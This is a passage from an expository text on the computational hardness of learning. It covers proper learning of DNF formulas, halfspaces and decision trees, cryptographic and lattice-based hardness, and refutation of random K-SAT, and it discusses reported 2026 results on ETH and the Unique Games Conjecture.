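| vertex 1 | 0111 | yes |
| vertex 2 | 1011 | yes |
| vertex 3 | 1101 | yes |
| vertex 4 | 1110 | yes |
| edge {1,2} | 0011 | no |
| edge {1,3} | 0101 | no |
| edge {2,3} | 1001 | no |
| edge {2,4} | 1010 | no |
| edge {3,4} | 1100 | no |

Vertices 1 and 4 have no edge between them, so we can colour both red, then make 2 blue and 3 green. For each colour, we write the AND of all variables whose vertices do not have that colour:

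- red: x₂ AND x₃
- blue: x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄
- green: x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄

The OR of these three terms fits all nine examples. The red term accepts vertex 4's instance, 1110, because x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The formula rejects edge {3,4}'s instance, 1100, because x₃ = 0 makes the red and blue terms false and x₄ = 0 makes the green term false. The same reasoning works for any correctly coloured graph. A vertex's instance has only one 0, and the term for that vertex's colour leaves out that variable, so the term accepts the instance. An edge's instance has 0s at two vertices of different colours, and every term contains at least one of those two variables, so the formula rejects the instance.

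Adding the edge {1,4} gives a new negative example, 0110. The red term accepts it, so the formula no longer fits, and no other three-term formula does either. Three terms would have to accept all four positive examples, so some term would accept the strings of two different vertices, i and j. That term can't contain x_i, which is 0 in the string of vertex i, or the negation of x_i, which is false in the string of vertex j. Likewise, it can't contain x_j or its negation. The term therefore ignores both positions and also accepts the string with 0s at both i and j, which is a negative example because every pair of vertices now has an edge.

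We can also recover a colouring from any formula that fits by colouring each vertex according to the first term that accepts its string. Two vertices joined by an edge can never share a term, so they get different colours. A graph is thus 3-colourable exactly when some 3-term DNF formula fits its examples. A graph with 100 vertices and 250 edges has 350 examples, and an efficient proper learner with ε = 1/700 would give a fast randomized algorithm for colouring it.

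The formula built from a colouring contains no negated variables, so the problem is hard even when the target is monotone and the learner may use negations.

Reducing from graph colouring doesn't show hardness for two terms, because checking whether a graph can be coloured with two colours takes only polynomial time. Pitt and Valiant instead reduce from set splitting, the problem Blum and Rivest use in their theorem on three-node networks. A set {1,3,8} becomes a negative example with 0s in positions 1, 3 and 8, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Proper learning of k-term DNF formulas is therefore hard for every fixed k ≥ 2, whereas the elimination algorithm learns a single term.

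### What changes when the learner may output 3-CNF

By the distributive law, the formula for the four-vertex graph expands into 2·3·3 = 18 clauses. Most are redundant, and what remains is

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄) AND (x₃ OR x₄),

with one clause for each edge. We could have written this formula down without knowing a colouring. For any graph, the AND of "x_i OR x_j" over all edges {i,j} fits all the examples. A vertex's string has only one 0, so it satisfies every clause, and an edge's string violates that edge's own clause.

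This also holds after we add the edge {1,4}, although the graph then has no 3-colouring. A learner that may output 3-CNF formulas can fit the examples of every graph, so we cannot use its success to decide whether a graph is 3-colourable, and the hardness proof no longer applies.

Learning faster this way takes more data. In the previous section's example with 100 variables, elimination over clauses is guaranteed to work with about 18 million examples, some 2,700 times the 6,700 that are enough for a proper learner with unlimited time. Both figures are upper bounds, so the extra data actually needed may be less.

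Enlarging a class can thus make proper learning easier. Pitt and Valiant note that the class containing all k-term DNF formulas and all k-CNF formulas is properly learnable, although the class of k-term DNF formulas alone is not unless RP = NP.

### Rules that count features

Halfspaces also become harder to fit when their weights are restricted. If the weights may be any numbers, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the data. But Pitt and Valiant proved that the problem is NP-hard when every weight must be 0 or 1, so that the rule has the form "at least t of these features are present".

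They start from zero-one integer programming. In this problem, we must select some of n items so that at least B of them come from a given set A, and at most b_i come from each of several other sets C_i. The learning problem has a variable for each item and n spare variables. Its examples enforce the requirements one by one:

1. The instance in which all spare variables are 1 and all items are 0 is positive, but it becomes negative if any one spare variable changes to 0. The rule must therefore count every spare variable, and its threshold t must be n.
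2. The instance with 1s at the items of A and at n − B spare variables is positive. To reach n, the rule has to count at least B items of A.
3. For each C_i, the instance with 1s at the items of C_i and at n − b_i − 1 spare variables is negative. To stay below n, the rule can count at most b_i items of C_i.

The items that the rule counts therefore form a valid selection, and every valid selection gives a rule that fits. A learner allowed to use other weights avoids the problem.

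Finding even one useful term of a long DNF formula is also hard. On the examples from a graph, an AND that accepts many vertex strings and no edge strings picks out a large set of vertices with no edges between them. Deciding whether a graph has such a set containing, say, half its vertices is NP-complete. Pitt and Valiant conclude that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can find an AND that accepts a fixed fraction of the positive examples and almost no negative ones whenever such an AND exists.

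### Longer formulas and lower accuracy

If a learner is allowed a few extra terms, so that it outputs ℓ-term formulas for k-term targets, the reduction turns it into an algorithm that colours k-colourable graphs with ℓ colours. Using the results on approximate colouring known in 1988, Pitt and Valiant could rule out efficient learners that use up to 2k − 3 terms, for k ≥ 4.

The argument from consistency fails for the class of all DNF formulas. An efficient learner may output a formula whose length is polynomial in 1/ε. With ε = 1/(2m), the formula can be long enough to include a separate term for every positive example, and such a formula always fits the data.

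In *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2007) proved that no polynomial-time PAC learner for DNF formulas can always output an OR of halfspaces unless NP = RP. An AND is a halfspace, so this covers learners that output DNF formulas. The result holds even when the output can have any length polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the target.

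In the original reduction, n terms are always enough, because each vertex can have its own colour. Alekhnovich and colleagues therefore build their examples from lists of r vertices instead of single ones. There are n^r such lists, so if the graph needs many colours, the number of terms needed for a good approximation can exceed any chosen power of n. They combine this with Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian's theorem that, for any γ > 0, distinguishing graphs that need about n^γ colours from graphs that need about n^(1−γ) is NP-hard under randomized reductions.

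They also proved two results for very small targets, again assuming NP ≠ RP:

- No efficient learner for ANDs of two halfspaces can always output an AND of ℓ halfspaces, for any fixed ℓ. Blum and Rivest had shown this for ℓ = 2.
- No efficient learner for 2-term DNF formulas can always output a t-term DNF formula, for any fixed t.

These rest on a theorem of Irit Dinur and colleagues about colouring elements so that every set on a list of three-element sets has at least two colours. Even when two colours are enough, finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard.

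Alekhnovich and colleagues found a slower proper learner for s-term DNF formulas, which takes time n^O(√(n log s)). It looks for a formula with short terms that fits the sample. If there is none, it splits the sample on some literal and handles the two parts separately. For formulas with polynomially many terms, its exponent is of order √n up to logarithmic factors, whereas the improper learner based on polynomial threshold functions has an exponent of order n^(1/3).

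Accepting lower accuracy does not help much either. Subhash Khot and Rishi Saket proved in *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* (2008) that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn 2-term DNF formulas by outputting t-term DNF formulas with accuracy 1/2 + η on every distribution, for any fixed t and η > 0.

Khot and Saket's theorem excludes weak learners with 2-term outputs whose advantage over guessing stays above a fixed constant. This is compatible with boosting, which allows a weak learner's advantage to shrink as n grows, and with the fact that 2-term DNF formulas are efficiently learnable by 2-CNF and therefore weakly learnable. Weak learning with 2-term outputs is in fact easy when the advantage can be small enough. Suppose that positive and negative instances are equally likely. A 2-term DNF formula is an AND of at most n² clauses with two literals each,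 and every negative instance violates at least one of them. Some clause therefore rejects at least 1/n² of the probability on negative instances, and it accepts all the positive ones, so its error is at most 1/2 − 1/(2n²). Such a clause is itself a 2-term DNF formula.

Khot and Saket also showed that the AND of two halfspaces is hard to learn weakly when the learner may output any function of a fixed number of halfspaces. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) proves that learning 2-term DNF formulas with such outputs is also NP-hard. Fixing the number of halfspaces excludes the 2-CNF learner, which outputs an AND of up to order n² clauses, each a halfspace.

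Less is known about outputs with more complicated boundaries. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) reported no NP-hardness result for learning ANDs of two halfspaces with polynomial threshold functions of fixed degree. *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) notes that there are known barriers to proving NP-hardness when the learner may output any rule that is quick to evaluate. In that case, researchers use other assumptions.

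### Small decision trees

For decision trees, the hard part is finding a small one that fits the data. The classic proof starts from set cover, the problem of covering all elements with as few sets from a list as possible. It assigns a variable to each set and turns each element into a positive example with 1s at the sets that contain it. The all-0 string is a negative example.

In a tree that fits these examples, the all-0 string's path must test, for each positive example, some variable that is 1 in that example. Otherwise the positive example would follow the same path and get the same label as the all-0 string. The sets tested on the path therefore cover every element, so a tree with k + 1 leaves exists only if there is a cover of k sets. Conversely, given a cover of k sets, a tree with k + 1 leaves can test them one after another and answer yes at the first 1.

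This proof fails if the learner can also make queries, that is, ask for the label of any instance it chooses. The target is the OR of the variables in a smallest cover, so the learner can identify those variables by querying each string with a single 1. But to answer its queries, we would first have to solve the set cover problem.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard*, found a target whose labels are easy to compute but whose smallest decision tree is hard to find. They start from vertex cover, the problem of choosing as few vertices as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen endpoint. The basic version of their target is 1 when the 1s in the input mark exactly the two endpoints of an edge, so we can answer a query by checking the list of edges.

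The path of the all-0 string again has to test at least one endpoint of every edge, so the variables on it form a vertex cover. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, Koch and colleagues show that a cover of size k gives a tree of size at most k + m + mn, while a graph whose smallest cover has size k′ requires a tree of size at least k′ + m. These bounds are too far apart to be useful. With 100 vertices and 300 edges, a cover of size 50 guarantees only a tree of size at most 30,350, while a graph whose smallest cover has size 55 is only guaranteed to need a tree of size at least 355.

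Koch and colleagues therefore enlarge the function by adding ℓ more blocks of n variables. The bounds become (ℓ + 1)(k + m) + mn and (ℓ + 1)(k′ + m), and the term mn does not grow. With ℓ + 1 = 7,000, the bounds are 2,480,000 and 2,485,000, so the size of the smallest tree now distinguishes the two kinds of graph. To extend this to learning, they also identify a small set of inputs on which every accurate tree must already be large.

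The final theorem holds for some fixed ε > 0. Suppose an algorithm can query a target that has a tree of size s = O(n), and also receives random examples of it. Suppose the algorithm runs in time t(n) and, with high probability, outputs a tree of size s with error at most ε. Then a randomized algorithm solves SAT, the problem of deciding whether a Boolean formula can be true, in time polynomial in t(n²·polylog n), where polylog n means a power of log n. If t is a polynomial, then RP = NP.

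The theorem holds for a fixed ε. Earlier proofs, even for learners without queries, needed ε to shrink with n, so they did not rule out a proper learner with running time (ns)^O(1/ε). Vitaly Feldman's 2006 proof that properly learning DNF formulas with queries is NP-hard also needed a shrinking ε. The theorem also holds when the learner is given the target itself, written as a larger decision tree than necessary.

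The result of Koch and colleagues applies to learners that must output the smallest possible tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends it to learners whose trees may be larger by any constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm is fast because it may output much larger trees, of size up to n^O(log s). Nobody has improved on that bound since 1989 without using queries or making the algorithm much slower.

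Under a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP, Alekhnovich and colleagues ruled out learners that make no queries and output trees of size s^k, for any fixed k. They take the set cover examples and replace each variable by the XOR of ℓ new ones. A tree must then test all ℓ new variables to determine the value of one old variable. A cover of k sets gives a tree with 2^(ℓk) leaves, but if every cover needs ck sets, a tree needs roughly 2^(cℓk). Multiplying the cover size by c therefore raises the tree size to roughly the power c. Because of this, their proof needs covers to be hard to approximate even when they contain only about log n sets, which requires the stronger assumption.

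### The results by assumption

In each row of the table, no polynomial-time learner can restrict itself to the listed outputs if the assumption holds.

| Assumption | Target | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP ≠ RP | k-term DNF, k ≥ 2 | k-term DNF | Pitt and Valiant |
| NP ≠ RP | DNF | OR of halfspaces | Alekhnovich and colleagues |
| NP ≠ RP | AND of two halfspaces | AND of ℓ halfspaces, ℓ fixed | Alekhnovich and colleagues |
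| NP ≠ RP | 2-term DNF | t-term DNF with accuracy 1/2 + η, t and η fixed | *Hardness of Minimizing and Learning DNF Expressions* |
| NP ≠ RP | decision tree of size s, queries allowed | tree of size s, fixed ε | Koch and colleagues |
| SAT has no randomized algorithm with running time 2^(n^λ), for any λ < 1 | decision tree of size s | tree of size s^k, k fixed | Alekhnovich and colleagues |
| Randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) | monotone formula of size n | monotone circuit of size n^((log n)^(1−α)), α > 0 fixed | Cavalar and colleagues |

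### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a 3-CNF formula can be true. It said that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, is a polynomial times

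2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)).

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model found independently. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) describes a simpler proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November. OpenAI's and Anthropic's algorithms use no randomness, so they also refute the version of the hypothesis that covers randomized algorithms.

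A lower bound derived from ETH has a false premise, so although the bound may still be true, its proof no longer gives any reason to believe it. The refutation has no practical effect on learners, because OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. ETH-based lower bounds still lose their support because they describe what happens as n grows without limit.

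The new algorithm is far from polynomial, so it does not affect the results that assume NP ≠ RP. It also does not contradict the assumption behind the theorem on trees of size s^k, because for every λ < 1 its exponent, n·log log n/√(log n), eventually exceeds n^λ, which makes it slower than 2^(n^λ).

Koch and colleagues further claimed that even subexponential learners for small trees are unlikely, and most of what their theorem implies here also still holds. If a learner runs in time 2^(n^a), their theorem gives an algorithm for SAT that runs in time 2^(n^(2a)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. For a < 1/2, this is below 2^(n^λ) for some λ < 1, which no known algorithm achieves. For a > 1/2, the theorem had no interesting consequence even before October, because exhaustive search is faster.

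*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) depended on the hypothesis more directly. It appeared in July, three months before the refutation. The paper considers learners that output monotone circuits when the target is a monotone formula of size n, built only from ANDs and ORs. The circuit may be as large as n^((log n)^(1−α)), for any fixed α > 0. Under the randomized hypothesis, such a learner needs time at least n^(c·log n) for some constant c > 0.

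Part of this result holds under the weaker assumption that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^O(√v). When the circuits may be only polynomially larger than the target, Cavalar and colleagues turn a 3-SAT formula into a learning problem of size N = 2^O(√v). A learner that takes time polynomial in N would therefore solve 3-SAT in randomized time 2^O(√v), which is much faster than the October algorithm.

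Stronger assumptions give stronger bounds. For example, if 3-SAT takes time 2^(v^0.9), the learner needs time at least N^Ω((log N)^0.8), which grows faster than any polynomial. This calculation does not automatically apply to the larger circuits in the main theorem, because their construction uses different parameters.

### What Unique Games adds

Progress on approximate colouring has closed the gap that Pitt and Valiant left in 1988. On September 14, 2026, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students at MIT posted a proof of the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the proof implies that it is NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable graph with any fixed number of colours. By the reduction from graphs, it then follows that unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn 3-term DNF formulas by outputting t-term DNF formulas, for any fixed t.

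This is a new proof of a known fact. Alekhnovich and colleagues had already ruled out such outputs for two-term targets, and every two-term formula is also a three-term formula. Khot and Saket had ruled them out even at 51% accuracy. The new proof adds only that the hard samples can come from ordinary graphs, so that every negative example has exactly two 0s.

Minzer's group had hurried to publish because of rumours that OpenAI had proved the related Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002. OpenAI released that proof on October 6, with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find approximations even slightly better than those from semidefinite programming, a standard method.

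In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of one determines the value the other must take. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, we can easily find one by trying each value for one variable, following the constraints to all the variables connected to it, and repeating for any that remain. The theorem is therefore about games in which the best assignment satisfies nearly all constraints. By the theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish these from games in which every assignment satisfies very few.

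A reduction from such a game to learning naturally produces samples that the best rule labels almost, but not entirely, correctly, which belong to the agnostic setting. A proof about consistent rules needs games that are hard even when some assignment satisfies them completely, and 4-to-1 games can be. In a 4-to-1 game, one variable's value can leave up to four possibilities for another, so following the constraints no longer finds the solution.

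None of the theorems in the table relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, and its proof does not strengthen any of them. The nearest link is vertex cover, which is now known to be NP-hard to approximate within any fixed factor below 2. Koch and colleagues reduce from vertex cover, but they only need hardness of approximation within a factor of 1 + δ for some small δ > 0, which was already known.

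## Classes that stay hard whatever rule the learner may output

A learner that cannot find a small DNF formula or decision tree may still find some other rule that predicts well. For richer classes, there is good evidence that no efficient learner succeeds, even one allowed to output any program that runs quickly. Servedio calls the functions in such classes inherently unpredictable.

All of this evidence has to depend on unproved assumptions, for the same reason as with proper learning. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could find a circuit that fits the examples, so every class of polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable.

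So far, assuming P ≠ NP has not been enough to prove that a class stays hard whatever rule the learner may output. If a graph has no 3-colouring, no 3-term DNF formula fits the examples built from it, but a 3-CNF formula always does. For a class to stay hard, no fast program of any kind can be able to predict the labels. Coin tosses are unpredictable in this way, but they almost never match a rule in the class. Researchers therefore look for classes containing rules whose labels no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses.

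### Functions that look random

A pseudorandom function family contains 2^n functions on n bits, one for each n-bit key. A small circuit can compute any of them from its key. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a randomly chosen member from a truly random function, even if it can query the function on any inputs. Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced these families for cryptography in the 1980s, and Valiant noted in his 1984 paper that they are hard to learn.

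Suppose a learner for such a family reaches error 5% from 10,000 examples when n = 100. We can run it on random instances labelled by an unknown function, then check its hypothesis on 100 new instances. If the function belongs to the family, the hypothesis gets about 95 right. If the function is truly random, every hypothesis gets about 50 right, because the label of any instance outside the sample is random and independent of the sample. (The probability that a given new instance was already in the sample is below 10^−26.) An efficient learner would therefore let us efficiently distinguish the family from truly random functions, which the definition of pseudorandomness rules out.

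The number of examples is not the obstacle, because the family has only 2^100 functions, as many as there are parities on 100 bits.

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. If any one-way function exists, then pseudorandom functions exist too, a result whose main step Johan Håstad and three co-authors proved. The class of all polynomial-size circuits then has no efficient learner, even if D is uniform and the learner may choose the instances.

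Proving that a simpler class is hard to learn requires simpler pseudorandom functions. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built some from five layers of majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. They assumed that factoring certain products of two primes takes more than polynomial time. Michael Kharitonov had earlier proved hardness for circuits of ANDs and ORs with a constant number of layers. He needed the stronger assumption that factoring such numbers is hard even for algorithms with a certain subexponential running time, which is longer than any polynomial. His proof does not specify the constant, so it does not show that DNF formulas, which have two layers, are hard to learn.

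### Breaking a code by learning to decrypt

Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* derives hard classes from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can choose random messages x and encrypt each one to get f(x). The pairs (f(x), x) are labelled examples of decryption, so a learner that could generalize from them would decrypt messages it had never seen.

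Servedio works through a version of the RSA system. The public key is N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that both leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. To encrypt x, we compute x³ and keep the remainder modulo N. To decrypt y, we compute y^d modulo N, where

d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3.

Anyone who knows p and q can calculate d. The assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find cube roots modulo N without p and q, even for a small fraction of inputs.

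For p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and d is 81/3 = 27. The message 7 becomes 343, which leaves remainder 13. To decrypt 13, we square repeatedly modulo 55:

| Power of 13 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 55 | 13 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 31 |

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the answer is 31·36·4·13 modulo 55, which is 7.

PAC labels are single bits, so the hard class contains a separate function for each bit of the decrypted message. If N has 2,048 bits, an attacker can run the learner once for each bit with ε = 1/20,480. When all the runs succeed, the hypotheses together decrypt a random message with probability at least 0.9. The attacker creates the examples by encrypting random messages. The encrypted messages are also random, as the attack requires, because cubing matches messages with encrypted messages one to one.

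Decryption by this method takes about as many squarings as N has binary digits, and each squaring depends on the one before, so it seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant avoided this by having each instance list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on, all modulo N. Learning is no easier, because a learner given only y could compute the rest of the list itself. But the target becomes much simpler. In the example, it only has to multiply the first, second, fourth and fifth numbers in the list.

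Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover had shown that circuits of depth O(log n) can carry out such multiplications, and any circuit of that depth has an equivalent polynomial-size formula. Polynomial-size Boolean formulas are therefore not efficiently learnable if cube roots modulo N are hard to find. Dana Angluin described the computation moved into the input as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant".

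Feature expansion, which helps learners with k-CNF formulas, here shows that even a short formula can hide a secret key.

Kearns and Valiant used similar methods to prove that constant-depth majority circuits and finite automata with polynomially many states are hard to learn. A finite automaton reads its input once from left to right and remembers only its current state.

In 2010 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson described cryptosystems with much simpler decryption, in which each decryption function depends on only order log n of the input bits. If these systems are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn juntas of that size, which are functions that depend on only that many variables. A junta on c·log₂ n variables has a decision tree with at most n^c leaves, so polynomial-size decision trees and DNF formulas would be hard to learn as well. The security of these systems depends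 on newer assumptions about random combinatorial problems.

### Lattices and intersections of halfspaces

Linear programming can be used to learn one halfspace efficiently, but nobody has a polynomial-time learner for the AND of two. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed that ANDs of many halfspaces are hard to learn, assuming that the unique shortest vector problem on lattices is hard. A lattice consists of all the sums of whole-number multiples of some given vectors. The problem is to find a lattice's shortest nonzero vector when it is shorter, by a factor of roughly n^1.5, than every lattice vector not parallel to it.

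Oded Regev built public-key systems that are secure if this problem is hard. Klivans and Sherstov proved that their decryption functions are ANDs of polynomially many degree-2 polynomial threshold functions. Feature expansion turns these into ANDs of halfspaces, so an efficient learner for such ANDs would break Regev's systems.

The number of halfspaces can be n^c for any constant c > 0, because we can add irrelevant variables. For example, padding the instances to n = m^20 variables turns an AND of m² halfspaces on m variables into an AND of n^0.1 halfspaces. The padded instances still have length polynomial in m.

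In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group examined it in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*. The algorithm does not undermine Klivans and Sherstov's theorem, which assumes only that the underlying problem is hard for lattices in general. The algorithm also needs a quantum computer and takes quasi-polynomial time, whereas the theorem concerns ordinary learners that run in polynomial time. Vardi's lower bound for decision trees is also unaffected, because it assumes the hardness of learning with errors, a lattice-related problem, in its unstructured form.

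Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm factors integers in polynomial time, so Kearns and Valiant's RSA-based hardness results apply only to learners without a quantum computer.

### Telling true labels from random ones

Cryptographic hardness proofs left a large gap between the classes with known efficient learners and the classes proved hard, and DNF formulas were in it. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz, 2013) introduced a way to prove hardness from random constraint problems instead of cryptosystems. *On Learning vs. Refutation* (Vadhan, 2017) later showed that the method's central idea exactly characterizes efficient learnability.

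Vadhan proved that a class has an efficient PAC learner exactly when it has an efficient algorithm for a task he calls refutation. The algorithm receives a list of labelled instances and must judge whether the labels are random. Answering "random" refutes the claim that some rule in the class fits all the labels. If some rule does fit, the algorithm may answer "random" with probability at most 1/3. If the labels are coin tosses, it must answer "random" with probability at least 2/3, whatever the instances are.

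One direction turns a learner into a refutation algorithm. Suppose that after m examples, the learner correctly predicts the label of a new instance with probability at least 2/3.

1. Take a list of 10m labelled instances and draw m of them at random, with replacement, as training examples.
2. Draw one more instance from the list and have the learner predict its label.
3. Answer "random" if the prediction is wrong.

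If a rule in the class fits the labels, the prediction is wrong with probability at most 1/3, and the procedure answers "random" only when the prediction is wrong. If the labels are coin tosses, the training examples reveal the last label only if they include that instance, which has probability at most 1/10. Otherwise the prediction is right with probability 1/2. Overall, it is therefore right with probability at most 0.6, and the procedure answers "random" with probability at least 0.4. Repeating the procedure on more examples makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

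The other direction builds a learner from a refutation algorithm. Take m instances with their true labels and replace the labels by coin tosses, one at a time, starting from the end. The probability of the answer "random" rises from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3, so the average replacement raises it by at least 1/(3m). This small effect is enough for a weak learner:

1. Choose a random position in a list of m instances. Put the new instance there, examples with true labels before it, and instances with coin-toss labels after it.
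2. Toss a coin for the new instance's label and run the refutation algorithm on the whole list.
3. If it answers "random", predict the opposite of the tossed label. Otherwise predict the tossed label.

By Vadhan's bound, the prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(6m). Boosting then gives a learner with any desired accuracy.

The equivalence also helps explain why this method covers classes that cryptography did not. With a random key and random inputs, a pseudorandom function must defeat every fast algorithm. To prove that a class is hard to learn, we only need to find, for each learner, a target and instances on which it fails. Daniely and colleagues note that this is a much weaker requirement than the cryptographic one.

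### Random formulas and an assumption that failed

A random K-SAT formula on n variables is an AND of m clauses, each an OR of K literals chosen at random. Any fixed assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 1 − 2^−K. For 100 variables and 1,000 clauses with K = 3, the expected number of satisfying assignments is about 10^−28, so the formula almost certainly has none. Proving this for a particular formula is the difficult part. A refutation algorithm must recognize most random formulas as unsatisfiable and never label a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

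Refuting a random formula gets easier with more clauses, since the algorithm can ignore the extra ones. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that refuting random 3-SAT formulas is hard when the number of clauses is any constant multiple of n, the number of variables. Proving that learning is hard requires a stronger assumption. A learner may use any polynomial number of examples, such as n^10, so refutation must stay hard with that many constraints.

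Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed hardness for a broad range of constraints besides ORs, and concluded that DNF formulas are hard to learn, as are ANDs of any growing number of halfspaces. Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer showed in *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) that the assumption is false, even in the cases the learning results needed.

Their algorithm looks for statistical patterns that the constraints force. Suppose each constraint requires exactly two of its four literals to be true. Two randomly chosen positions in a satisfied constraint then have the same truth value with probability 1/3. But when the constraints are random and there are enough of them, any two positions agree in about half the constraints under every assignment. The algorithm can certify this for all assignments, which proves that none of them satisfies every constraint. Order n constraints are enough, up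 to logarithmic factors.

Let t be the smallest number such that no distribution over satisfying patterns looks uniform on every set of t positions. Allen and colleagues refute random instances with about n^(t/2) constraints. For the constraints behind the DNF result, t is at most 4 however many literals each constraint has, so about n² constraints are enough. The assumption required the number needed for refutation to exceed any fixed power of n as the constraints grew longer.

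For an OR of K literals, however, t = K, because every pattern with an odd number of true literals satisfies the OR, and a random pattern of this kind is uniform on any K − 1 of the K positions. The algorithm therefore needs about n^(K/2) clauses, so longer clauses make refutation harder for the best known methods. *Sum of squares lower bounds for refuting any CSP* proves that polynomial-time algorithms based on sums of squares, a powerful family of optimization methods, need this many clauses, up to logarithmic factors.

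### From random K-SAT to DNF formulas

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, had already replaced the earlier assumption with one that uses only ORs. They assume that for every power n^c there is some K for which no polynomial-time algorithm refutes random K-SAT formulas with n^c clauses. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, calls the earlier assumption "rather speculative", whereas researchers have studied random K-SAT for decades.

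The proof treats an assignment as the unknown rule and clauses as the instances. A clause gets the label "yes" if the assignment violates it. In a satisfiable formula every clause would then be labelled "no", and a learner could simply always answer "no". To get both labels, the reduction groups clauses into bundles. For N examples, each bundle has M = 2^K·ln(4N) clauses, rounded up. For each example, toss a coin:

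- On heads, take the next M clauses of the given formula and label the bundle "no".
- On tails, make a bundle of M new random clauses and label it "yes".

If the given formula is random, the two kinds of bundle have the same distribution, so no learner can predict the labels better than chance. If some assignment satisfies the formula, it satisfies every bundle labelled "no" and almost certainly violates a clause in every bundle labelled "yes". For K = 3 and N = 1,000, a bundle has 67 clauses, and a fixed assignment satisfies 67 random clauses with probability about 0.00013. With roughly 500 bundles labelled "yes", the probability that every one contains a violated clause is about 0.94. The labels then follow the rule "this assignment violates some clause in the bundle". By the argument above, a learner for these rules can tell the two cases apart and so refutes random K-SAT formulas.

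This rule is a short DNF formula if we describe each bundle with one bit for each of its M clauses and each of the 2n literals. The bit is 1 when the clause does not contain the literal. The assignment violates a clause exactly when the clause contains none of the n literals that the assignment makes true. That condition is an AND of n bits, and the rule is the OR of M such ANDs.

M grows only as log n, because K is a constant and N is polynomial in n. The theorem therefore covers DNF formulas with any number of terms that grows faster than log n. If a learner for them needs n^7 examples, the reduction uses about n^7·log n clauses. The best known refutation algorithms need about n^8 clauses when K = 16, so the learner would give a refutation algorithm that needs fewer. The same would hold at a larger K for a learner that needs more examples.

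The hardness of learning DNF formulas implies that ANDs of halfspaces and finite automata are also hard to learn. The negation of a DNF formula is an AND of ORs, and each OR is a halfspace, so ANDs of more than order log n halfspaces are hard. This is far fewer than the n^c halfspaces in the lattice result. For finite automata, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz repeat each n-bit instance n times, so that an automaton can check the first term of a DNF formula on the first copy, the second term on the second copy, and so on. The automaton needs two states for each bit it reads, to record whether the current term is still true, and one accepting state, which makes 2n² + 1 states for n terms.

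By boosting, none of these classes has an efficient learner that reaches even 51% accuracy on every distribution.

The assumption about random K-SAT has some support beyond the failure of known algorithms. Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always distinguish satisfiable K-SAT formulas from those in which the best assignment satisfies only about a 1 − 2^−K fraction of the clauses, as in a random formula. Many SAT solvers search for resolution proofs, but other results show that with fewer than about n^(K/2) random clauses, every resolution proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long. These results don't prove the assumption, because the hard formulas in Håstad's theorem may be specially constructed rather than random, and the resolution results cover only one family of algorithms.

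### How much hardness random K-SAT can give

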